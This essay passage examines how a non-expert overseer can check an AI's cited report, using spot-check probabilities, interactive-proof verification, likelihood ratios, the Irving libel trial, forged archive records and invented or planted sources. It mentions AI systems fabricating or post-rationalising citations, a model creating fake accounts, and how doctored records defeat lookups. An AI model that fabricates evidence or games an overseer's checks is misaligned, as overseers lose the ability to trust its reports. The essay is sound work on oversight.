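*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found, as predicted, that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars (d = 0.49, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. An earlier pooled estimate, from 14 studies, was 0.42. There was no good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details than truth-tellers. The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, as liars outside a laboratory usually do.

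An effect of that size is of little use for judging one person. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) note in *The verifiability approach to deception detection* that when the effect size (d) is 0.5, a randomly chosen truth-teller gives more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar only about 64 per cent of the time.

They repeated one of the original experiments with 72 participants. Some stole an exam from a university mailbox while others went about their normal business on campus. After being warned that the interviewer would check whether the details could be verified, everyone wrote a statement claiming to have gone about normal business. Truth-tellers gave 7.2 checkable details on average and liars 3.8. The effect size was 0.50, less than half the original study's 1.14. Counting all the details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, with an effect size of 0.80.

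Only 46 per cent of the participants thought anyone was likely to check. This is a serious problem for the method, because liars face a dilemma only if they expect a check. If they don't, they can mention a friend, a café and a receipt, and score as well as an honest person. Among the 33 people who did expect a check, the estimated effect was somewhat larger, at 0.64, but the group was too small to show that expecting a check made a difference.

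Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, add that most of the studies were too small, that the method's inventors co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects, and that nobody had shown the method to work in the field. They think investigators do better to look for contradictions between a statement and independent facts. In their view, the best current advice is to let the person give a free account and only then introduce the outside evidence, gradually. The manager could do the same with the corrosion model by asking the AI when the run started, which file it used and what it returned before opening the log.

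Counting checkable details is even less useful with an AI. The water report would get the highest score for its forty citations before the manager had looked up any of them. The manager has to do some checks and decide how many.

### How many of the forty to check

Suppose that four of the forty citations are false and the manager looks up ten at random. The manager misses all four only if they are all among the thirty left unchecked. The probability that the first false citation is unchecked is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the other 39 citations are unchecked, so the probability for the second is 29/39, followed by 28/38 for the third and 27/37 for the fourth. Multiplying the four fractions gives 0.30, so the manager has a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one false citation.

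In general, if F of N citations are false and the manager checks n of them, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − n, F) / C(N, F),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible positions for the false citations in which the manager misses every one. With a single false citation the formula reduces to n/N, which for ten checks out of forty is 25 per cent.

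| False citations among 40 | Chance that 10 random checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38 |
| 2 | 44% | 31 |
| 4 | 70% | 21 |
| 10 | 96% | 10 |

A spot check is therefore a good way to detect an AI that fabricates often, but it will probably miss a single false citation in an otherwise careful report. That one citation may be enough to make the conclusion wrong.

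The manager can improve the odds by choosing which citations to check. A false source for the town's population would be embarrassing but harmless, whereas if citation 17 is the only evidence that lead rose elsewhere, the report's advice is unsupported without it. Suppose the conclusion depends on five of the forty citations. Ten random checks would include all five only about once in 2,600 tries. Checking just those five takes half as many lookups and, if the lookups are accurate, finds any false one among them.

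The manager could then spend the other five lookups on a random selection from the remaining 35. If four of those 35 are false, the five checks have a 48 per cent chance of catching at least one. Even a minor fabrication is a reason to go back and check everything. Random selection also prevents anyone from predicting which minor citations will go unchecked. For the same reason, the manager should make the selection after receiving the report.

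To find the five, the manager can check whether the conclusion would still stand without each citation. The manager doesn't need to know chemistry to do this, but does need to follow the outline of the argument, so even this way of checking anchors involves a little content judgement. The manager shouldn't let the AI choose the five, because it could pick its best sources.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

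This arithmetic assumes that the manager never misreads a catalogue entry, but Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes. Their model adapts *interactive proofs* from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person with limited time.

The person sets δ in advance, the highest probability of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate, and starts with an evidence value of 1. In each round, the person picks something to check, the AI supplies the relevant details, and the person carries out the check. If the check fails, they reject the claim and stop. If it passes, they multiply the evidence value by 1/q̄, where q̄ is the highest probability that a false claim could pass that check, given how reliably this person performs it. They accept the claim once the value reaches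 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5 per cent, and reject it if the rounds run out first.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim then gets through with probability at most δ, whatever the AI answers. When the claim is false, the evidence value is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so it does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

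The formula q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q) accounts for human error. Here q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every botched check ends in a pass. If a correct check would catch at least half of all false claims, a person who never botches a check needs five passes for a 5 per cent bound, and a person who checks correctly nine times in ten needs six.

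Mistakes also make the person less likely to accept a true claim. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

The water report fits the model badly. Suppose that one of the report's 40 citations is false and the manager draws one at random each round, with repeats allowed. A draw misses the false citation 39 times in 40, so q is 0.975. For a 5 per cent bound, the manager needs 119 passes, the smallest n for which 0.975ⁿ is at most 0.05. On average, those draws would cover about 38 different citations, and the other 81 would be repeats.

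Checking all forty citations once takes fewer lookups than the random procedure and is more accurate. If the manager does each lookup correctly 99 per cent of the time, the random procedure needs 120 passes, and the manager is guaranteed only a 30 per cent chance of accepting a sound report. With forty lookups, the manager misses the one false citation at most 1 per cent of the time and accepts a sound report at least 67 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in their conference schedule when it has 100 requirements. Someone who checks correctly 90 per cent of the time needs 332 passes, or 1,663 if only one question in five is a random draw and the rest follow up on the conversation. They note that checking the whole list once would settle the matter if nobody made a mistake.

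Many small checks are sometimes more reliable than one large one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking an AI's multiplication of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The person could redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error if done correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person manages this 93.8 per cent of the time, so a wrong result could get through up to 6.2 per cent of the time. The person could instead use Freivalds' check, which multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the outcomes. A wrong result passes this check at most half the time. Five such checks take the same total effort as redoing the multiplication, but they let a wrong result through at most 3.3 per cent of the time and still accept a correct one at least 91 per cent of the time.

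The small checks work better than the large one only if each is so much easier that the gain in reliability outweighs two disadvantages. The person has less effort to put into each check, and a true claim has to pass all of them. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it also meets both error targets, and the small checks no longer have an advantage. An expert who finds the full check easy may have no reason to split it up. No people took part in the example, so all its figures for human reliability are assumptions.

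Each Freivalds check has at least an even chance of catching a mistake anywhere in the multiplication, whereas looking up one citation, though easy, leaves the other thirty-nine unchecked. This is a reason to prefer Raemon's automatic comparison to a spot check wherever a program can do the work, since the program can go through the whole list.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If the AI is allowed to fix whatever failed and resubmit the report, a false conclusion gets another chance to pass each time. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of ten passes is about 40 per cent.

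### How much a passed check is worth

A passed check supports a claim only to the extent that false claims pass less often than true ones. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the manager thinks the water report is as likely to be right as wrong. The AI has a good search tool, so it cites real articles either way. Say 95 per cent of right reports and 90 per cent of wrong ones pass a check that every cited article exists. The ratio is then 1.06, and a pass raises the manager's confidence from 50 per cent to 51. If only 5 per cent of wrong reports passed, the ratio would be 19, and a pass would raise the manager's confidence to 95 per cent.

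The ratio depends on which claim the manager has in mind. Looking up citation 17 nearly settles whether the article is real, but it is almost no evidence on whether the town should change its disinfectant. The historians who trusted the College because of its references treated evidence for the first kind of claim as evidence for the second. Further lookups help only if wrong reports tend to fail them. If the AI took all its references from a library database, the fortieth lookup adds almost nothing to the first.

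The Verifiability Approach also has a low ratio. If the counts of checkable details follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, about 60 per cent of truth-tellers and 40 per cent of liars score above the midpoint between the two averages. A score above the midpoint then has a ratio of 1.5, which would raise an investigator's confidence that someone is telling the truth from 50 per cent to 60.

The evidence value in the model of Zhang and colleagues is a cautious version of the same ratio. If true claims always pass, one random draw from the forty citations has a ratio of at least 1/0.975, or about 1.03, so the manager needs many draws. Zhang and colleagues point out that the evidence value is not the probability that the claim is true. For example, a manager who began with odds of one to four that the report was true and reached an evidence value of 20 would then have odds of five to one in its favour,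 or a probability of about 83 per cent.

Using better sources doesn't always raise the ratio. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a student fellowship report from the University of Chicago, Dunn designed procedures for checking an AI's claims and then tried to defeat them. The strictest required several reputable sources from the AI and another that the evaluator had found. The claim that scientists had conclusively shown the existence of precognition (paranormal knowledge of the future) still passed, with support from an encyclopedia, a news report and books by academics. Dunn suspects that believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, so a search for it mostly finds believers' writing. The test was harsh, because Dunn wrote the claim to fool the procedure and counted any source that a reader could reasonably take as support. Dunn still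 recommends the procedure for near-term models.

A failed check can be much more informative than a pass. In the example with the search tool, 5 per cent of right reports and 10 per cent of wrong ones fail the existence check, so a failure halves the odds that the report is right and lowers the manager's confidence in it from 50 per cent to 33. This is the best reason to check the anchors *first*, even for someone who doubts that a clean set of citations shows much. Suppose that looking up forty citations takes 80 minutes, that a chemist's review takes 16 hours, and that the manager sends back any report with a false citation before the chemist sees it. Doing the lookups first saves time if more than one report in twelve fails them. An automatic check would save time at a much lower failure rate. The actual rate depends on how often current systems fabricate citations, which researchers have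 measured. If nearly every report passes, the manager will usually spend time on the lookups and still need the chemist's review.

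## The view that the content must still be judged

People who hold this view can agree that lookups are quick and that a failed one is worth knowing about. But they argue that a report can pass every lookup and still mislead its reader, so the manager of the water utility will eventually need the chemist. Their best evidence comes from a libel trial about history books.

### David Irving's footnotes

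The British writer David Irving published long books on the Second World War, full of references to German archives. Deborah Lipstadt, an American historian, wrote that he denied the Holocaust and falsified evidence. He sued her, and the trial began in London in January 2000. English law required Lipstadt to prove that her claims were true, so her lawyers hired Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, to compare Irving's books with their sources.

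Until then many historians had trusted the footnotes. Evans's report to the court, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, describes a widespread assumption among historians that Irving's scholarship was acceptable. Irving also pointed to the footnotes in his own defence, arguing that a dishonest historian would not tell readers where to find the documents, let alone post them on a website. The Verifiability Approach relies on similar reasoning.

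Evans recalls in *Denial* that he worked with two research students from 1997 until July 1999. They examined 19 events that Irving said showed Hitler to be "probably the best friend the Jews had in the Third Reich". They divided up the events and met every couple of weeks to compare findings. The report came to 740 pages, and Irving cross-examined Evans for 28 hours. Even if the three worked on the report for only a quarter of their time, they spent about a month of skilled work on each event, minus the time spent on other parts of the report.

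The judge, Charles Gray, found the criticisms "almost invariably well-founded". His judgment, reproduced by the online archive Holocaust Denial on Trial, describes many kinds of distortion. Irving relied on a police sergeant's testimony without telling readers that the sergeant was a Nazi who had taken part in Hitler's failed 1923 putsch. He wrote that Hermann Göring "goggled" as Hitler disciplined a looter, but admitted in court that he had no evidence for this. In his account of a two-day meeting in 1943, he moved a reassuring remark of Hitler's from the first day to the second, when Hitler had spoken of killing Hungary's Jews.

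At 1.30 p.m. on 30 November 1941, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, telephoned his subordinate Reinhard Heydrich from Hitler's headquarters. Himmler's handwritten note of the call includes the lines "Judentransport aus Berlin" (transport of Jews from Berlin) and "Keine Liquidierung" (no liquidation). In *Hitler's War* (1977), Irving wrote that Hitler had "summoned" Himmler and "obliged" him to pass on this order. He printed a photograph of the note and called it "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had issued a general ban on killing Jews.

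The note is real, Himmler wrote it, and it contains those words, but read properly, they don't support Irving's claim. *Transport* is singular, and the note says "from Berlin", so it concerned one train. (The SS massacred the people on a train that reached Riga that day.) Neither line mentions Hitler. Himmler's appointment diary suggests that the two men did not meet until lunch, after the call, and Irving conceded that he had no evidence of an earlier meeting. An entry from the next day said that administrative leaders of the SS had to stay where they were. Irving misread *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews") and took the entry as an order that Jews were to stay where they were.

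Irving had hidden none of this. Anyone could have confirmed in minutes that the note existed, but to see what was wrong with his account, a reader had to know German, decipher the old handwriting and think to check the appointment diary.

However, much of what Evans did was anchor checking. In a book on Joseph Goebbels, Irving wrote that Jews had committed 31,000 frauds in one year, mainly insurance swindles. He cited Interpol figures from a news agency, a newspaper article and two books about Berlin. Frum's review of Evans's book, also titled *Lying About Hitler*, quotes what Evans found when he looked them up. The two books did not support the claim. The news agency, which Goebbels's ministry controlled, had reported a Nazi police chief's press conference and had printed no Interpol figures. The police chief had given the number for a different year and had not blamed every case on Jews.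 Official statistics for 1932 recorded 74 people, Jewish or not, convicted of insurance fraud in Germany. (The judgment has "no more than 74 Jews", which is correct but easy to misread as a count of Jews.) Someone who was not a historian could have found most of this with a good dictionary, though not quickly, since Irving gave no page numbers.

The team also checked Irving's account of the bombing of Dresden, to see whether he distorted evidence on other subjects. He had relied on a copy of a police report that put the number of dead at 250,000, which was the real figure with a zero added. The man who supplied the copy told Irving that he could not vouch for it, so asking where it came from would have been enough to cast doubt on the figure. These two checks might have discredited Irving years earlier, even if nobody had reread Himmler's note.

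Confirming a fault also takes less knowledge than finding it. Gray was a judge, not a historian of Germany, but he could see the problem once Evans had pointed out the singular noun. The manager could pay a chemist to look for faults and then ask to see each one in the source. This can still be slow. The trial lasted three months, and the two sides had agreed to do without a jury because they thought the issues were too complex for one.

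The manager can also check whether the errors tend to favour one conclusion. Gray noticed that nearly all of Irving's errors favoured Hitler, and reasoned that honest mistakes would not be so consistent. If honest mistakes are independent and equally likely to help or hurt an author's conclusion, the chance that ten of them all help it is 1 in 1,024. An AI could produce the same pattern without intending to deceive, by searching only for sources that agree with what it has already written, but its report would still be slanted.

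Expert readers make mistakes too. Gray did not accept that Irving had suppressed a widow's letter about Hitler's reaction to the shootings in Riga, partly because the evidence was at least third-hand. He also thought Irving had a reasonable argument about the wording of another of Himmler's notes.

### What the citations leave out

Suppose twelve towns switched to the new disinfectant, lead rose in four of them, and the AI's report cites only those four. The report passes the checks because every source exists and supports the sentence that cites it. A report that covered all twelve towns fairly would also pass. Since a pass is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and passing is no evidence that the selection was fair.

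An overseer can find some omissions by reading the rest of the source. In 1945, the captors of a German officer named Bruns secretly recorded him describing an order that prohibited mass shootings "on that scale" and adding that they were to be carried out "more discreetly". Irving cited this as an order to stop the murders and left out the rest, which anyone who opened the transcript would have seen.

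But reading the cited sources does not help when the missing evidence is in a document the author never mentions. On the night of 9 November 1938, as Nazis attacked Jews and synagogues across Germany, the head of the security police sent a telegram ordering officers not to interfere. Irving left it out of his account, in which Hitler knew nothing of the violence until late and then tried to stop it. Only a reader who already knew about the telegram could notice the gap. Looking for contrary evidence in the text does not help much either, because Irving could point to many passages in his books that criticised Hitler.

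People who test nonfiction books by sampling run into the same difficulty. In an *epistemic spot check*, a reader investigates some of a book's claims to judge how far to trust the rest. One blogger who regularly did this later realized they had caught a mistake only because they already knew that China was ahead of Europe in almost everything around the middle of the last millennium. Without that knowledge, the same check could easily have led to the wrong conclusion, and a procedure that caught such mistakes every time would take far longer than a spot check.

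A commenter suggested checking the book's arguments instead, since a reader can sometimes spot a fallacy without knowing the subject. The blogger replied that this can justify rejecting a book but not trusting it, because a valid argument may start from false assumptions. Spot checks on citations have the same limitation.

The best reply to the argument from selection is that an overseer can also look for missing evidence. If a regulator keeps a list of every town that has changed its disinfectant, the manager can compare it with the report and find the eight missing towns without knowing any chemistry. Where no such list exists, a second AI could search for contrary evidence, as Raemon proposes for high-stakes work. However, the instructions published with *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* tell the AI to give only the best source for each claim unless the user asks for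 a comparison. That makes the answer easier to read but hides any disagreement among the sources.

The reply works well for towns, because someone can count them. It works less well for historical documents or for studies that use different names for the same thing. A second search can also miss what the first one missed, as Dunn's search for "precognition" did. Even when the search succeeds, someone has to decide whether the eight towns had pipes like this town's, and a judge may ignore the counterevidence. Selection is therefore the strongest argument for judging the content. An independent search reduces the problem, but the overseer seldom knows how much is still missing.

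### Claims with nothing to look up

An overseer can't check the water report's inference from another town's pipes to this one's by opening a source. The same is true of an original proof, an engineering design, a forecast or a plan, but most such outputs contain parts that the overseer can look up or test.

| Output | What the overseer can look up or run | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
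| Proof | Cited lemmas (results that other people have proved); a formal proof checker | Whether the lemmas apply; whether this is the theorem the overseer needs |
| Design | Data on the materials; tests of a prototype | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Forecast | Past data; the results of the AI's earlier forecasts | Whether this case resembles the past ones |
| Plan | Prices, legal limits, delivery times | Whether the steps will achieve the aim, and at what cost to other things |

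A proof can cite a true lemma and still be wrong. For example, every finite list of numbers has a largest member, and a textbook will confirm it. But a proof that applies this lemma to all the numbers below 1 is wrong, because there are infinitely many of them and none is the largest. A reader who looks up the lemma will catch the error only if they also check whether the proof meets the lemma's conditions.

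A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it would catch an invalid step without the overseer having to follow the reasoning. The overseer, or someone they trust, must still read the theorem's statement and definitions, because the checker will also accept a flawless proof of a slightly different statement.

Forecasts have no equivalent. If an AI has made a hundred forecasts at 70 per cent and about seventy came true, the manager has some reason to trust its percentages on similar questions. But that record cannot show whether the next forecast will be wrong. The manager also cannot wait to see whether lead levels rise, because the report is meant to prevent that harm.

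The best reply is that an overseer can often turn reasoning into something to check. The utility could dig up a few lengths of its old pipe, run water with the new disinfectant through them, and measure the lead. That would replace part of the AI's argument with a measurement the manager can read. A chemist would still have to judge whether results from a few weeks in a test rig would hold for years underground, but that question is narrower than the manager's original one and would take less time than reviewing thirty pages.

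### Whether the source produced the answer

A source can support an answer without having helped produce it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, study this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve documents before they answer. Suppose someone asks such a system for the capital of Germany, and it retrieves one document saying that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If it takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is *faithful*. If it answers from its training and then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text. If it cites the nightlife document just because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect.

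Answering first and attaching a source afterwards is called *post-rationalisation*. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A support check tests only the second condition.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. After the model answered a question from five documents, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when it was chosen at random, and 57 per cent of the time when it was one the model had identified as relevant but not cited. They summarise this as up to 57 per cent of citations being unfaithful. That goes too far, because the figure comes from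 documents altered to attract a citation, not from the model's ordinary citations.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control without the planted words. In one case the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. When they added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. When they planted the words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved for 9 to 15 per cent of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. It almost never moved in the control.

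Khan and Bhuyan concede that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check the cases by hand to see which explanation fits. Both experiments show that citations can follow matching words, but neither directly measures how often a normal citation has nothing to do with the answer.

Once an overseer has confirmed that a cited article supports a claim, it doesn't matter for that claim whether the AI found the article before or after reaching its conclusion. People often reach a conclusion first and look for a source later, and the article's content is the same either way.

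It is less convincing for the report as a whole. The clean citations gave the manager indirect justification because they suggested that the AI had been careful. But if the AI settled on its conclusion first and then searched for forty articles that matched, the citations are not evidence that it weighed the research. Such a search also tends to leave out studies that disagree. And if the article behind citation 17 is later retracted, the AI may give the same advice with a new citation, because its answer never depended on the old one.

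Wallat and colleagues suggest a test for this but did not run it. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relied on it should change its answer or turn to other evidence. The manager could give the AI a copy of the article altered to show lead falling instead of rising, and ask for the report again. If the AI still cites the article as evidence of a rise in lead, the manager knows that it isn't using the article's content. If it drops the citation and keeps its advice, the result is harder to interpret, because the advice may properly rest on the other thirty-nine articles.

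## The view that records must be secured before they can serve as anchors

If somebody has altered a record to agree with a claim, the claim will pass a check against that record, however careful the overseer is. People who hold this view would therefore secure the records first.

Doctored records limit how much a support check can raise confidence in a claim, however carefully the source is read. Suppose that true claims always pass the check, and that 5 per cent of false ones pass because the manager of the water utility misreads the source. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a pass raises the manager's confidence from 50 per cent to 95. Now suppose that someone has doctored the record for one false claim in five. Those claims always pass, and 5 per cent of the other false claims still do, so 24 per cent of false claims pass (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). The ratio drops to about 4.2, and a pass raises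 the manager's confidence only to 81 per cent. Even if the manager never misread a source, the ratio would be 5 and confidence would rise only to 83 per cent. In general, the ratio can't exceed 1/t, where t is the share of false claims that come with a doctored record.

A capable deceiver who expects a lookup has a reason to make t as large as possible. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model created fake accounts, so an AI can create false witnesses itself. But in the best-documented cases of doctored records, people altered paper documents.

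### John Drewe and the gallery archives

John Drewe, a British confidence man, is believed to have sold about 200 forged paintings, and he did it mainly by inventing histories for them. *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century* (Bailey, 1999) reports that in 1986 he answered a magazine advertisement in which the painter John Myatt offered "genuine fakes". Myatt imitated modern artists such as Ben Nicholson and Alberto Giacometti, but he used household paint. Houghton (2003), who ran the library and archive at the Tate gallery in London, writes in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that the paintings were not good forgeries. She recalls a Nicholson expert who doubted one of them but, after seeing the paperwork, said he must be mistaken.

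Drewe's simpler method was to forge photocopies. He asked an archive for a copy of something on a dealer's headed paper, pasted in sale details he had typed on an old typewriter, and copied the result. He could also add the archive's stamp to make it look like a copy of a document in a national collection. Looking for the original in the archive exposes this kind of forgery. When dealers' papers reached the Tate for confirmation, the archivist could not find the originals. She first suspected misfiling or theft, then began to suspect that they had never existed.

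Drewe also planted false records in the collections, where people checking a painting's history would find them. He put a photograph of a forged Giacometti into an album of works handled by the Hanover Gallery in the 1950s. At the Tate and the National Art Library at the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A), he replaced at least three old exhibition catalogues with versions that listed his paintings. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) describes how he rusted the staples and stained the pages.

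The album baffled Houghton, because a member of staff sat a few feet from the readers, who numbered at most five. But archivists usually watch for people removing material, not adding it. At Drewe's trial, the archivist testified that a reader might have removed a page while staff were briefly out of the room and brought it back on another visit (Bailey 1998, *Exploitation of the Tate Archives*). Drewe had also given the Tate £20,000 for cataloguing, and the gallery hoped for more. The archivist reported her suspicions about him, but nobody acted because she had no concrete evidence.

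The fraud lasted about ten years. Drewe was using the Hanover Gallery's records in 1991 and the scheme ended in 1996, so the photograph may have gone undetected for up to five years. One of the catalogues was finally exposed because the National Art Library owned two copies and Drewe had replaced only one. Anyone could tell the copies apart without judging Giacometti's brushwork, because Drewe's version listed three Giacomettis and illustrated one of them, while the other copy listed a single Giacometti and had no pictures.

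Expert judgement had mixed results. The Giacometti Foundation noticed a surge of dubious works with dubious papers, but a former director of the Tate accepted forged Nicholsons, and the painter Nicolas de Staël's widow accepted forgeries of his work. When a court sent Drewe to prison for six years in 1999, the police had traced only sixty of the paintings.

### The Himmler papers

In May 2005 the British writer Martin Allen published *Himmler's Secret War*, which argued that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler in 1945 on Winston Churchill's orders. The accepted account is that Himmler killed himself after British troops captured him. Allen cited letters in the UK National Archives. A reader who ordered the files there would have found the letters, so Allen's references would have passed an existence check and probably a support check.

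The letters were forgeries. The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* recounts that a historian of the war wrote to the archives in October 2004 to question documents that Allen had used. Staff made a limited examination and reached no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a *Daily Telegraph* journalist, raised the matter again, and his newspaper paid for a laboratory to test five of the papers. According to the Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005), the examiner found that letterheads on correspondence dated 1945 had come from a modern laser printer and that the ink signatures had pencil tracings beneath them.

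Investigators later identified 29 forgeries in about a dozen files, and Allen had cited all of them in one or more of his three books. Lewis reports in *Writer based books on forged national archive files* that someone planted them between 2000 and 2005, so the earliest could have gone undetected for about five years. Nobody has established who did it. Allen was apparently the only reader who had ordered every file involved, but he denied any part in the forgery. Prosecutors decided against a trial, partly because of his poor health.

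The text of the letters should also have raised doubts. In one forgery, dated October 1943, the diplomat Victor Mallet called himself ambassador to Sweden, a rank he did not hold at the time. History News Network's *Martin Allen*, an extract from Fenton's later account, adds that all 29 were typed on four typewriters and that many were in files on unrelated subjects. The archives judged six of the 29 to be forgeries without a laboratory test, because their formatting, dating and style resembled those of the proven forgeries.

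The case gives some support to judging the content, since a historian raised doubts eight months before the laboratory reported its findings. But the staff who received those doubts could not settle them, whereas laser printing on a letterhead supposedly from 1945 needs very little interpretation.

Allen suggested that after he saw the genuine documents, somebody replaced them with clumsy forgeries to discredit him. This is far-fetched, since it requires 29 replacements, but a dated copy of each file from before his visits would have settled the question directly.

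The archives hold over 27 million records, and about one in a million is a known forgery. A random sample would almost certainly have missed all the forgeries, but a reader checking the evidence for Himmler's murder would have opened the files that held them. An archive's low overall rate of forgery is therefore a poor guide to whether the documents behind one surprising claim are genuine.

### Invented references in citation indexes

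A false entry can get into a citation index without anyone visiting an archive. Information Matters explains that services such as Google Scholar collect the references inside papers as well as the papers themselves. If several authors cite an article that does not exist, a search for its title can return an entry that seems to confirm the article is real.

Papers cited made-up articles as real before language models existed. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes one that served only to show how the publisher Elsevier wanted references formatted. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a selective index, cited it.

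AI produces such references in much larger numbers, and sometimes produces the same one repeatedly. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) followed the growing number of papers that cite an article he never wrote. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, featured in Digital Humanities Now, argues that the reference is a predictable result of how models generate text. Two researchers could therefore each get it from a model without copying the other's paper. The manager might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, even though both got the reference from similar software.

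Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. To avoid counting obscure real works as inventions, they counted a title as real if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed several papers citing it. That rule is sensible for a cautious estimate, but as a check on a single citation it could let through both Elsevier's sample and the article Williamson never wrote.

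Publication removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained. The leader of another study, which found over 4,000 fabricated references, told Retraction Watch that this contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). *GhostCite* (2026) warns that later models may learn the false references from the papers that contain them.

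People can also add fake papers to an index on purpose. Someone credited twelve fake papers to a cat named Larry Richardson, and the papers collected nearly 150 citations within hours. Google Scholar took a week to recognise them as fake, according to RNZ's *Fake citations causing real-world damage* (2025).

Searching for an author's name may not help either. BeSpacific's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes a study of two nonexistent people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who appear as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors in hundreds of AI-written documents. Models tend to give the experts they make up the same names, so a search for one of them could turn up what looks like a career.

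Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a partial remedy. Some academic search tools copy the details of each reference from a fixed collection of papers instead of letting the model write them. This almost eliminates invented references if the collection itself is clean. The manager can get much of the same protection by opening the article on the journal's own site and treating an index entry only as a pointer to it.

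### Websites written for AI systems to find

Many AI systems search the web before they answer, so a new page can become a source almost immediately. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes writing a page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The writer made up everything on the page and took first place in the ranking. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating its claims.

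The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary force Wagner, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the British think tank Demos questioned five models in three languages about 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine used dead soldiers in meat products. Miller (2026), who co-wrote the study, says in *AI Manipulation* that the foundation's material turned up through 437 links on sites that reinforced each other, which made one source look like many.

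Flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that the questions were leading and that the study did not show that anyone had built the sites specifically to mislead AI. OpenAI said that its model in the study had since been retired and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

Other researchers have asked different kinds of question. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested four chatbots in 2025, and Riddle, a website about Russia, reports the overall result. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics that pro-Kremlin sites covered and mainstream outlets mostly did not. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticise earlier researchers for asking few questions and not explaining how they chose them. Greene and Shapiro wrote a program that generates questions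 from propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and give the main figures in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

| Study | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions to five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% of answers matched propaganda narratives, and fewer on ordinary news questions |
| ISD, as reported by Riddle | Questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots | 18% of answers had pro-Kremlin narratives or links to related sources |
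| Demos, as reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet, five models | 16.6% treated the material as legitimate or endorsed it; another 30.9% gave no warning about the source |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage, 128 answers from each of two models | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |

The studies count different things, so their rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the danger depends heavily on the topic. A question about a well-covered event brings up many reliable pages, while a question about an event that never happened may bring up only made-up pages about it. An overseer who asks an AI about something obscure is at greater risk and is also less likely to notice a mistake.

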